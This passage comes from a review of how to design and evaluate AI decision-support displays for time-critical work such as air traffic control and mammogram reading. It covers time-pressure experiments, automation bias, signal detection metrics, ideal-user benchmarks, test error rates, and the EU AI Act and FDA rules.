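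- **Proactive-Light:** it recommends an action and waits for the controller to confirm;
- **Proactive-Strong:** it starts the action and notifies the controller, who can veto it.

CODA handles only non-critical tasks and gives short reasons for its actions. Controllers keep every decision about separation. Veyrié and colleagues held workshops with expert controllers to work out when the modes should change and which explanations to show, but they don't measure effects on performance in their paper. The veto looks like a weak safeguard when a controller is busy, because silence can mean either that the controller agreed or that the controller never looked.

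### The same task in 25 or 12 seconds

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, compared deadlines of 25 and 12 seconds per decision. Participants accepted or rejected an automated adviser's choice of uninhabited vehicle for each mission, as in the experiment on confidence labels described earlier.

People given 12 seconds instead of 25 used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display improved accuracy, and people trusted it more and found it more usable. But it didn't reduce the harm from the shorter deadline. For example, if transparency raised accuracy by 5 percentage points at either deadline and the shorter deadline lowered it by 5, people with the better display and 12 seconds would do only as well as people with the plain display and 25 seconds.

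The result is still fairly encouraging for transparent displays, since people could benefit from one in 12 seconds. The fuller display in the earlier experiment had a fixed layout, which people can learn to scan. A new paragraph for every decision would probably work less well. Better accuracy here also doesn't necessarily mean people caught more errors, since in the earlier experiment they only got better at accepting correct advice.

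### Advice before or after the operator's own answer

A designer can also change when the advice appears. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had members of the public prescribe medicines to fictional aliens by applying logical rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but weaker one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The best medicine scored 1 and the weaker one 0.5, so the AI alone averaged 0.70. It also gave a short reason that people could easily check.

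In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half had no timer. The others had a timer that counted down a recommended 60 seconds per alien and turned red at zero, though nothing happened if they went over. Some people saw the advice immediately, while others had to answer on their own first and could change their answer after seeing it.

| | Average score | Seconds per alien | Share of wrong or weaker advice followed |
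|---|---|---|---|
| **No timer** | | | |
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| **Timer** | | | |
| No AI | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

The order made no clear difference without the timer. With the timer, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster but followed more bad advice. Their average score was about the same, so they earned more points per minute (1.08 against 0.83). Showing the advice first would therefore suit a long queue of cases where only the total score matters.

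However, the scores probably understate the harm, because half of the bad advice recommended a weaker medicine that still earned half a point. In many safety-critical decisions, a wrong choice has no partial benefit, so the difference between following 59% and 44% of bad advice could matter much more than it did in these scores.

In the smaller experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks, with the timer on in every other block. The timer didn't significantly increase overreliance when the advice came first. But people who had worked with the timer kept up their faster pace once it was off, which made the timed and untimed blocks harder to compare. Operators might also keep rushing for a while after a busy spell.

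Swaroop and colleagues also split people into two equal groups by how much bad advice they followed. People who overrelied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten. The group that overrelied less did better than the AI alone and better than people without AI, while the other group generally did no better than the AI alone. This is partly true by definition, because following less bad advice raises the score. But the pattern mostly held when the researchers formed the groups from the first half of the session and scored them on the second half.

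Under the timer, people who habitually overrelied on the advice averaged 55% on hard puzzles when they saw it first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others did about equally well either way, and were faster with the advice first. These figures come from people who saw a random mix of formats, probably only 20 or so in each group, so they need to be checked in a larger study. Personality questionnaires didn't significantly predict who would overrely, so a designer who wanted to adapt the display would have to watch how each operator responds to wrong advice, for example in training.

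Changing the display from case to case can also be risky. When the puzzles weren't timed, people who got the advice first on only some of them followed more of the bad advice than people who got it first on all of them.

Another option is to leave out the recommendation and show only the information behind it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which deals with decision support for time-critical medical events, cites research in which people engaged more deeply with an AI's explanations when they were given no recommendation. Operators then can't simply accept the AI's answer, but they have more to work out themselves, which may not be worthwhile when they have only seconds to decide.

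### Rushing with time to spare

A deadline can harm decisions even when people have enough time. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 crowdworkers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlighted words that had influenced the AI, and a third saw a reason written by ChatGPT.

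Each person judged eight reviews under each of three pay schemes. One paid 50 cents for a right answer. Another also deducted 80 cents for a wrong answer. The third paid the 50 cents only if the right answer came within 30 seconds.

People rushed under the time limit, taking about 20 seconds per review instead of about 30 and leaving a third of the allowed time unused. Their accuracy fell slightly. With either kind of explanation, they switched to right advice less often and gave up more of their own right answers for wrong advice. ChatGPT's reasons had improved both measures without the time limit, but most of that benefit disappeared with it. Only the effect of time pressure on overall accuracy was significant in the regressions, so the other differences are uncertain.

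The threat of losing money, by contrast, made people take 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer over the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. *Raising the Stakes* also found that higher stakes slowed people down without improving their performance.

Spotting fake reviews is very different from working in a control room or a clinic. People can barely do it (they are right about 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing), and the AI was wrong on half of the reviews in the experiment. ChatGPT's explanations had no connection to how the AI reached its answer, and it could have written one for either verdict. Trained operators have far better judgement to rely on, but they may also rush when they see a countdown, so a designer should test a display without one before adding it.

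### Air traffic controllers in simulation

Three European projects tested explanations with air traffic controllers. None compared longer and shorter deadlines, so their findings about time come mostly from the controllers' opinions.

The simulations by Westin and colleagues were part of a project called MAHALO. (Westin and colleagues report 34 controllers; Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) report 35 in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, which offers design guidelines from the same project.) Each controller first solved 36 conflicts unaided. Four to six weeks later, they received three kinds of advice: solutions that imitated their own, solutions that imitated the group's, and solutions that an algorithm had optimised without regard to anyone's preferences. Each kind appeared at all three levels of transparency.

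Transparency had no significant overall effect on any of the seven measures, which included acceptance, workload and response time. If anything, controllers responded slightly less favourably to the fuller displays.

Matching the advice to the controller had inconsistent effects. In the Swedish simulation, controllers generally accepted the personal advice as given and often adjusted the optimised advice. In one of the two Italian scenarios, the pattern was reversed. Controllers responded faster to personal advice than to group advice in only one of the four scenarios. Workload varied with the kind of advice in only one scenario, where no two kinds differed significantly from each other.

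Some of the inconsistency came from how much space each controller likes to leave between aircraft. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, controllers whose usual margin was close to that of the optimised advice typically left its planned distance unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. The display stated the planned distance, so controllers who wanted a different one could see the difference immediately. A more informative display can therefore lower acceptance for a good reason. But the optimised advice used target distances of 6.6 to 10.7 nautical miles, above the required 5, so these controllers were expressing a preference rather than correcting a mistake.

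Controllers may find personalised advice easier to accept, but a tool that imitates a controller's habits may also reproduce the controller's mistakes. A match between the tool's advice and the controller's plan is then weak evidence that the plan is sound.

Hurter and colleagues asked controllers to compare the plain solution with the heatmap and the storyboard. All 11 experts (10 according to the paper's abstract) preferred the plain solution, mainly because it was straightforward and let them decide faster. Six of the 10 students also chose it, while three chose the heatmap and one chose the storyboard. The experts also rated the plain solution more acceptable than either alternative, although trust didn't differ significantly among the three displays.

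Controllers complained that the heatmap covered important information on the radar, and thought the storyboard took too long to read. Most saw little use for the AI's solutions when only two aircraft were in conflict. With three or more, they thought the plain solution could help but the fuller explanations would be less useful. This is a problem for explanations, because controllers have the least time to read them in the conflicts where they most need help.

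These preferences don't show which display leads to better decisions. Controllers watched 45 seconds of traffic, then had to view the display for at least 30 seconds and at most 60. They rated the effects on their job performance themselves. There was even slight evidence from brain recordings that the experts reacted more favourably to the storyboard than to the plain solution, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

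The third project, TAPAS, studied when controllers want explanations. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes tests of two tools, one for resolving conflicts up to 10 minutes ahead and the other for planning traffic flows a day in advance. Spanish operational staff used them in three-day simulations.

For live conflicts, the controllers wanted to see only which aircraft were involved, how soon the conflict would occur, how close the aircraft would come, the best solution, and when the aircraft should return to its planned route. They preferred to see one solution by default, with others available on request. Most said more information wouldn't have changed their understanding, because they had little time to read it and already knew enough from experience.

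Even the planning staff found some of the detail excessive. Their tool could show step by step how the algorithm had reached its solution, which they thought would be useful in training and certification but not in daily work. They cared more about a solution's effects, such as how many flights it would delay. They trusted an existing algorithm that assigns delays without explanation, because it solves the problem. Users appreciated explanations during training but rarely looked further once they understood the general approach.

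Valle and colleagues also made the conflict tool malfunction while it was carrying out solutions automatically. The controllers noticed in every run and took over. This is encouraging, but noticing a system failure is different from spotting one bad recommendation among many good ones. The researchers didn't compare displays in these runs, so the explanations may not have helped.

| | Westin and colleagues | Hurter and colleagues | Valle and colleagues |
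|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | No overall effect of transparency | Experts rated the plain solution most acceptable | Controllers tended to accept workable solutions even if they would have chosen others |
| Workload | No overall effect of transparency | Controllers feared that fuller displays would increase it | Questionnaires and interviews, without a comparison of displays |
| Performance | No overall effect on response time or on changes to the planned distance | Self-rated only | Observation, questionnaires and interviews |
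| Catching wrong advice | Not measured | Not measured | Controllers noticed every malfunction, but the displays weren't compared |

Controllers clearly like short displays for live conflicts. The simulations can't show whether short displays make them more likely to accept a bad turn.

### Explaining weaknesses in advance

If operators have no time to read an explanation during a decision, the designer can give them one beforehand. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) found that people did better with an AI's help when they had learned about its weaknesses beforehand. A dynamic control task is closer to operating a plant or a vehicle than judging hotel reviews is, because the situation keeps changing while the person acts.

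The air traffic tool that did badly in storms shows how much such knowledge could help. With the earlier penalties of 20 for wrong advice and 5 for a check, accepting all advice marked 90% gives an average penalty of 3 per decision. A controller who has learned to check that advice in storms reduces the average to 1.8 without reading anything extra on the screen. A controller with no time to check can still use their own plan in storms.

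This works only if the operator can recognise the dangerous condition at a glance, as with "unreliable in storms" but not "unreliable on inputs unlike the training data". The warning should also be specific. In the city-photo experiment described earlier, people who learned that an AI was overconfident in general rejected more of its correct advice as well as more of its wrong advice. The weaknesses may change when the supplier updates the model, so operators would need new training with each major version.

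### Sending uncertain cases to people

A system can also use its uncertainty estimate to decide who handles a case, instead of showing the estimate to an operator. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* describes a Dutch study of this approach, led by Sarah Verboom. In the Dutch screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. Under the proposed system, an AI reads each one first and estimates the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate is. If the uncertainty is low, the AI's decision stands, and the woman is cleared or called back for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

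The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the average cancer probability for the most suspicious region. For a probability p, entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The binary entropy of a probability p is 1 bit when p is 50%, about 0.47 when p is 10% and about 0.08 when p is 1%. The AI therefore counts as certain when p is close to 0 or 100%.

The researchers had 41,469 past examinations from 15,522 women. They used half the data to set the cutoffs and the other half to test the system.

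| | Two radiologists | AI with radiologists for uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women called back, per 1,000 examinations | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected, per 1,000 examinations | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The system worked because the uncertainty estimate separated easier cases from harder ones. The AI's AUC was 0.96 on examinations where it was certain and 0.87 on the rest. But on the examinations it would have handled alone, it found 85.4% of the cancers, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists. The reported rates imply about 77 cancers in this group, of which the AI would have missed about 11 and the radiologists about 9. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance, but no person would have looked at the mammograms in which the AI missed a cancer.

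The study was retrospective. The researchers combined the AI's results with readings that radiologists had already made, so nobody worked with the system. Radiologists who knew they were seeing only uncertain cases might read them more carefully or call back more women. They might also need more time for each case, and then reading 38% fewer examinations would save less than 38% of their time. Verboom says measuring the saving would require a trial with new patients.

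The AI alone would also have made 19% of the decisions to call a woman back. According to Verboom, most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, so the approach might be more acceptable if radiologists also reviewed the AI's callbacks. This would add only about 4 or 5 readings per 1,000 examinations, or 19% of the 23.6 callbacks.

Routing removes the time problem for the cases the AI handles and leaves people more time for the others. Where a person has to approve every action, the system could still use uncertainty to decide how much attention each case gets. For example, an air traffic tool might send a conflict with no clearly good solution to the planning controller several minutes early. Results from the earlier radiology experiment also favoured dividing cases between people and AI over having both work on the same ones. The safety of any such arrangement depends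 on how often the system is certain but wrong, so the cutoffs need the same checks as a confidence figure.

### Choices by time available

Most of the evidence comes from puzzles, simulations and past records, so designers still have to make some assumptions when applying it to a working display.

| Time to decide | What to try | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Show one recommendation in a fixed layout, with only the facts needed to act on it | Evidence that controllers prefer this; inference that it makes decisions safer |
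| Seconds | Teach the system's known weaknesses beforehand | Evidence from a control task; inference for real operations |
| Seconds | Show low confidence as a simple signal, and have operators practise what to do when it appears | Mostly inference, with some support from the pilots who used a confidence display for icing |
| Seconds | Give the advice earlier if the forecast is good enough, and avoid a visible countdown | Inference from experiments in which people did worse with less time or with a timer |
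| Minutes | Ask for the operator's own answer before showing the advice, at least on hard cases | Evidence from puzzles that this reduces overreliance under time pressure; inference for trained operators |
| Minutes | Keep one solution on the main display and let operators open reasons and alternatives | Evidence that controllers want this; inference that it helps them catch errors |
| Hours or longer | Show a plan's expected effects, with the detailed reasoning available for training and review | Evidence from planning staff's opinions; inference about the quality of their decisions |
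| Hours or longer | Send uncertain cases to more people or to more experienced ones | Retrospective evidence from mammography; inference elsewhere |

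## Testing the system with operators before use

After choosing a display, designers still have to find out whether it helps operators make better decisions. Earlier research is a poor guide because its results are mixed. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 7 found that a change such as adding an explanation improved appropriate reliance, 5 found harm and 6 found no clear effect. Designers can use past cases to check whether the confidence figures are calibrated, but not to learn how operators will respond to them.

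### Groups, people and conditions

A full test compares five groups working on the same cases.

| Group | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – |
| Advice alone | No AI | The effect of the advice |
| Advice with a confidence figure | Advice alone | The effect of the figure |
| Advice with an explanation | Advice alone | The effect of the explanation |
| Advice with both | Advice with only one of them | Whether the second addition still helps beside the first |

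A trial can fail to answer its main question if it lacks a comparison group. The trial of boxes and typical examples as explanations for advice on chest X-rays had no group that received advice alone, so it could not test whether either type of explanation was better than none.

Five groups of 30 would take 150 operators, which is more than most hospitals or control centres can spare. Each operator can instead use several displays in turn, on different cases. The order then has to vary between operators, or the effect of practice will look like a benefit of whichever display came last. Habits may also carry over from one display to the next, as when people who had worked with a timer kept rushing after it was turned off. If there are still too few operators, it is probably best to compare only the display the organisation wants to use with advice alone.

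The participants should be the people who will use the system, with the training they would get before using it and the same deadlines and other work they would have in service. A controller who gets 25 seconds in service shouldn't get two minutes in the test. The designer should also measure whether the display makes the controller neglect other aircraft.

Some of the advice in the test has to be wrong, or the test can't measure overreliance. Errors the system has actually made are better than invented ones. The designer should score operators' responses to right and wrong advice separately, and record how long each decision took and what the operator did after rejecting a recommendation.

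Choosing the main outcome in advance also helps. If a display has no effect and the study measures 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant.

### Better judgement or more acceptance?

A display can raise the hit rate, the share of correct advice that operators accept, either by helping them recognise correct advice or simply by making them more likely to accept any advice. Signal detection theory has a separate measure for each effect.

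Suppose the operator forms an impression of how good each recommendation is. Right recommendations tend to make a better impression than wrong ones, but the impressions overlap. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong recommendations, in standard deviations. The operator accepts any recommendation whose impression is above a cutoff, and the bias, c, is the position of that cutoff relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means the operator leans towards accepting.

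If H is the share of right advice that operators accept and F is the share of wrong advice that they accept, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2,

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0 because half of the curve lies below its centre, and z(0.90) is 1.28.

For example, a system that is right 75% of the time might have two possible displays. With display A, H is 0.90 and F is 0.40, so d′ is 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53.

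| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (H) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Wrong advice accepted (F) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.64 |
| c | −0.51 | −0.82 |
| Correct decisions | 82.5% | 83.8% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, per 1,000 cases | 100 | 125 |

Operators using Display B are more accurate overall and have a slightly higher d′, but they catch fewer of the system's errors. Per 1,000 cases, they reject about 38 fewer right recommendations and accept 25 more wrong ones. Display B is therefore better only if accepting wrong advice is less than 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. In air traffic control, it is probably far more harmful than that. Display B's accuracy advantage also disappears if the system is right less than two-thirds of the time.

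Suppose operators made 900 decisions on right advice and 300 on wrong advice with each display. If the decisions were independent, the difference of 0.11 in d′ would have a margin of error of about 0.27, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference of 0.31 in c would have a margin of only about 0.13. The test would show that display B made operators more willing to accept advice, but not that it made them better at telling right advice from wrong.

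If an operator accepts every recommendation, z is infinite, so analysts usually add 0.5 to each count of accepted recommendations and 1 to each total before calculating the shares. They should also calculate d′ for each operator before averaging, because pooling data from cautious and trusting operators can make the group look worse at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones than its members are.

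### Why ratings aren't enough

A questionnaire is much cheaper than this kind of testing, but a trust rating doesn't show whether an operator trusts only the right advice or all of it. Trust ratings and reliance can also change by different amounts. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured their reliance afterwards. In that study, by Klingbeil and colleagues, reliance fell less than trust ratings did. A hospital that looked only at such ratings might overestimate how careful its doctors had become.

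Satisfaction ratings have a similar problem. An operator who accepts a wrong recommendation and never learns the outcome has no reason to give the display a lower rating. Display B might well get the better ratings because its users disagree with the system less often.

Interviews and ratings are still useful for finding out what is wrong with a display. For example, they revealed that controllers disliked the heatmap partly because it covered information on the radar.

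### Comparing operators with an ideal user

A result of 83.8% is hard to judge without knowing the best result anyone could get with the display. If that is 84%, the operators are using the display almost perfectly, but if it is 95%, they could do much better.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose comparing people with an ideal user who sees the same information and knows how often the AI and the person are each right in similar cases. Their method requires operators to give their own answer before they see the AI's advice.

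Suppose an operator and an AI disagree on 40 of 100 cases. Each case has only two possible answers, so either the operator or the AI is right whenever they disagree.

| AI's confidence | Disagreements | AI is right | Operator is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Low | 20 | 6 | 14 |

Always following the AI gives 24 right answers and never following it gives 16, so the baseline is 24. The ideal user follows the AI only when its confidence is high and gets 32 right answers, 18 by following it and 14 by not following it. The operator's judgement and the confidence figure can therefore add at most 8 right answers.

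Suppose real operators follow the AI in 25 of the 40 cases and get 26 right, 6 fewer than the ideal user. An ideal user who had to follow the AI 25 times would choose all 20 high-confidence cases and 5 of the others, and would get 30 right. So following the AI too often accounts for 2 of the 6 (the reliance loss), and following it in the wrong cases accounts for the other 4 (the discrimination loss). Telling these operators to trust the AI less would address only the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

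Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments this way. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. They did worse than the ideal user mostly because they followed the AI on the wrong questions. They also followed it more often than the ideal user would have, which Bansal and colleagues had suspected was why explanations didn't help, but this accounted for little of the shortfall.

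In a study by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal user would have gained little over copying its answers, so no display could have made people and the AI together much better than the AI alone. A designer who has operators' unaided answers can calculate this possible gain before recruiting anyone for the full test.

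The ideal user's score can be too high, though. If every case is unique and the analyst works out the best decisions from the same cases used for scoring, the ideal user in effect already knows the answers. Guo and colleagues used this generous version for their main results and checked it against a stricter one that groups similar cases. The problem is much smaller for a display with only a few confidence levels.

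Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation calculated only from the case and the AI's answer can't help an ideal user who already sees both. For example, a heatmap adds nothing for someone who can extract everything relevant from the X-ray. Any benefit must come from helping real people use information they already have, and only a test with people can measure that.

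The comparison is fair only if the operators know enough to find the best decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39, the researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know how the researchers will score them and be able to judge how often the advice is right. Operators in a test should therefore know how much worse it is to accept a bad turn than to reject a good one.

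Hullman and colleagues also distinguish a bad decision from a bad outcome. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain hasn't made a mistake if it stays dry. Likewise, a controller who accepts advice correctly marked as 99% likely to be right may have decided well even if the advice turns out to be wrong. The correct rejection rate counts that case as a failure, which is right for measuring safety but not for judging the controller.

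### How many errors to include

Experimenters often make the AI's advice wrong in at least a quarter of cases, because otherwise they would see too few errors to study. A deployed system may be wrong in 1% of cases or fewer. This difference can bias the results in either direction.

A test in which the AI's advice is often wrong can make operators look safer than they will be in service. Suppose accepting wrong advice is 20 times as bad as rejecting right advice, and an ideal user has the d′ of 1.53 from display A. The user's best cutoff between accepting and rejecting advice depends on how often the advice is wrong.

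| Share of advice that is wrong | Right advice the ideal user accepts | Wrong advice the ideal user accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32% | 2% |
| 1% | 96% | 61% |

The same person, with the same skill and sound reasoning in both settings, would catch 98% of the errors in the test and 39% in service. Real operators may adjust less than this, but their attention also tends to fade when nothing goes wrong for weeks.

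A test with many errors can also make the system look worse than it is. Suppose advice raises accuracy by 10 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 30 when it is wrong. On average, the advice lowers accuracy by 10 points in a test where 50% of it is wrong, but raises accuracy by 8 points in service where 5% is wrong. Operators may also come to distrust a system that keeps failing and reject good advice they would normally accept. If the researchers pick errors that are unusually hard to spot, overreliance will look worse than it would with typical errors.

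If a test reports the hit rate and correct rejection rate separately, readers can recalculate the overall result for a different AI error rate. The recalculated result may still be wrong, because operators behave differently when the error rate changes. Measuring a correct rejection rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 decisions on wrong advice, which requires about 400 cases if 25% of the advice is wrong and 10,000 if 1% is.

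A cheaper option is to give each operator a long run of right advice followed by one error, and count how many operators catch it. This test also needs about 100 operators for the same precision. With fewer operators, the designer could test at two error rates, such as 25% and 5%, and see how much the correct rejection rate drops at the lower one. If it drops a lot, the result at 25% is weak evidence of how operators will perform in normal use.

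### Mammogram readers and wrong AI suggestions

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested 10 readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years of experience. The readers looked at 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, at the same 60 with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas and scored them from 0 to 100. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers chose many of the cases because the system had made real errors on them.

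| | Cases | Readers right without AI (median) | Readers right with AI (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the AI missed | 14 | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy women whom the AI flagged | 14 | 21% | 39% |

For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' sensitivity (the share of cancers they found, not d′) fell by 32 percentage points. If an AI missed 20% of cancers, for example, that drop would lower overall sensitivity by 6.4 points, and the AI would have to raise detection of the other cancers by 8 points to offset this.

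The second row is more surprising, because readers did better when the AI was wrong. They may have become less willing to flag anything by the second round, which would explain both rows. The low scores beside some marks may also have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI made three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the 10 readers wrongly flagged it without AI, and two did with it.

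All the readers worked without AI first, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the AI from that of the second reading. The eye tracking suggests that they looked at the missed cancers a little less actively, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This difference of about 6% seems too small to explain such a large drop in detection. The readers may have looked at the cancers and dismissed them because the AI hadn't marked them.

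The 32-point drop may not carry over to a clinic, because two-thirds of the women in the test set had cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in normal screening, and the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases. Another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, used 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, and found that AI support raised average accuracy. The two results are compatible, because AI can help on average and still do serious harm in the cases it gets wrong.

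Making the system mark more areas would reduce its misses but increase reading time. According to AuntMinnie, readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more.

### Using the controllers' own exam

Mammogram readers can check their answers against a biopsy or years of follow-up, but air traffic control often has no single right answer, so someone has to judge how well the traffic was handled. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents with the assessment that NATS uses for trainee controllers on its five-month basic course, which follows requirements from the UK regulator.

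Two experimental agents, Hawk and Falcon, controlled simulated traffic by themselves in a series of tests. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient routes. Each agent handled three 30-minute exercises that its developers hadn't seen. Instructors graded the agent and wrote a report on each run, and a certified assessor then decided whether it had passed in each area. Trainees have to pass in every area.

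| | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Controlling | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Planning | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Coordination with other sectors | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Both agents failed on safety, although the assessors noted that the agents had kept the aircraft apart. Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart without further instructions, regardless of the wind or how slowly a pilot responds. Hawk's assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation in this sense. A test that counted advice as right whenever two aircraft stayed 5 nautical miles apart would have missed all of these.

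Experts' scores also contain error. When at least seven instructors graded each of 19 runs by trainees and agents, the average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59. That is far better than chance, but too low for a test to depend on one instructor. The instructors were about as consistent in grading agents as in grading trainees.

The exam doesn't show whether controllers use advice well, because no controllers worked with the agents. It could be adapted to test this by having instructors grade controllers working with and without the tool, ideally without knowing which display each controller had.

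### What the rules require

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the European Union's AI Act are directly relevant to these displays. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many uses in medicine and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's website has the text of each article on a separate page.

| Article | What the developer has to provide |
|---|---|
| 13 | Instructions that state the tested accuracy and what could change it and, where applicable, information for interpreting the output and the system's ability to explain it |
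| 14 | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system |
| 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, with the level and the measures used declared in the instructions |

These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

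A developer could meet the accuracy requirements by stating an accuracy figure in the manual, without ever showing how confident the system is in a particular recommendation. The articles also don't require a trial showing that operators decide better with the information than without it. Article 14 comes closest because it requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they should catch.

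Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In the city-photo experiment, a warning about overconfidence did little to improve decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the Act should require only awareness, and propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on automation bias.

Aviation has separate rules. Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover human factors as well as technical assurance. An explanation that meets EASA's objective for validity may still not help a controller spot a bad turn.

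In the United States, the FDA's nonbinding guidance mainly covers which decision-support software counts as a medical device and is therefore subject to the agency's device rules. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 29, 2026 and replaced one issued on January 6. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software that analyses medical images falls outside the exemption from device status, so an AI that reads X-rays counts as a device however clear its explanations are.

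Other software can qualify for the exemption if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A blog post by the training company CITI Program lists what the FDA wants clinicians to see, including the data behind the software, the results of clinical validation, known limitations and any missing inputs.

Urgent decisions make the exemption harder to get, because a clinician may have no time to review the software's advice independently. According to the National Law Review, the FDA removed most of the language that automatically classified software for time-critical decisions as a device, but left it in at least one place. The FDA also said it will consider urgency and the degree of automation when judging whether clinicians can review the advice independently. The exemption therefore depends on whether clinicians could check the advice, and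 a developer doesn't have to show that clinicians catch more errors by checking it.
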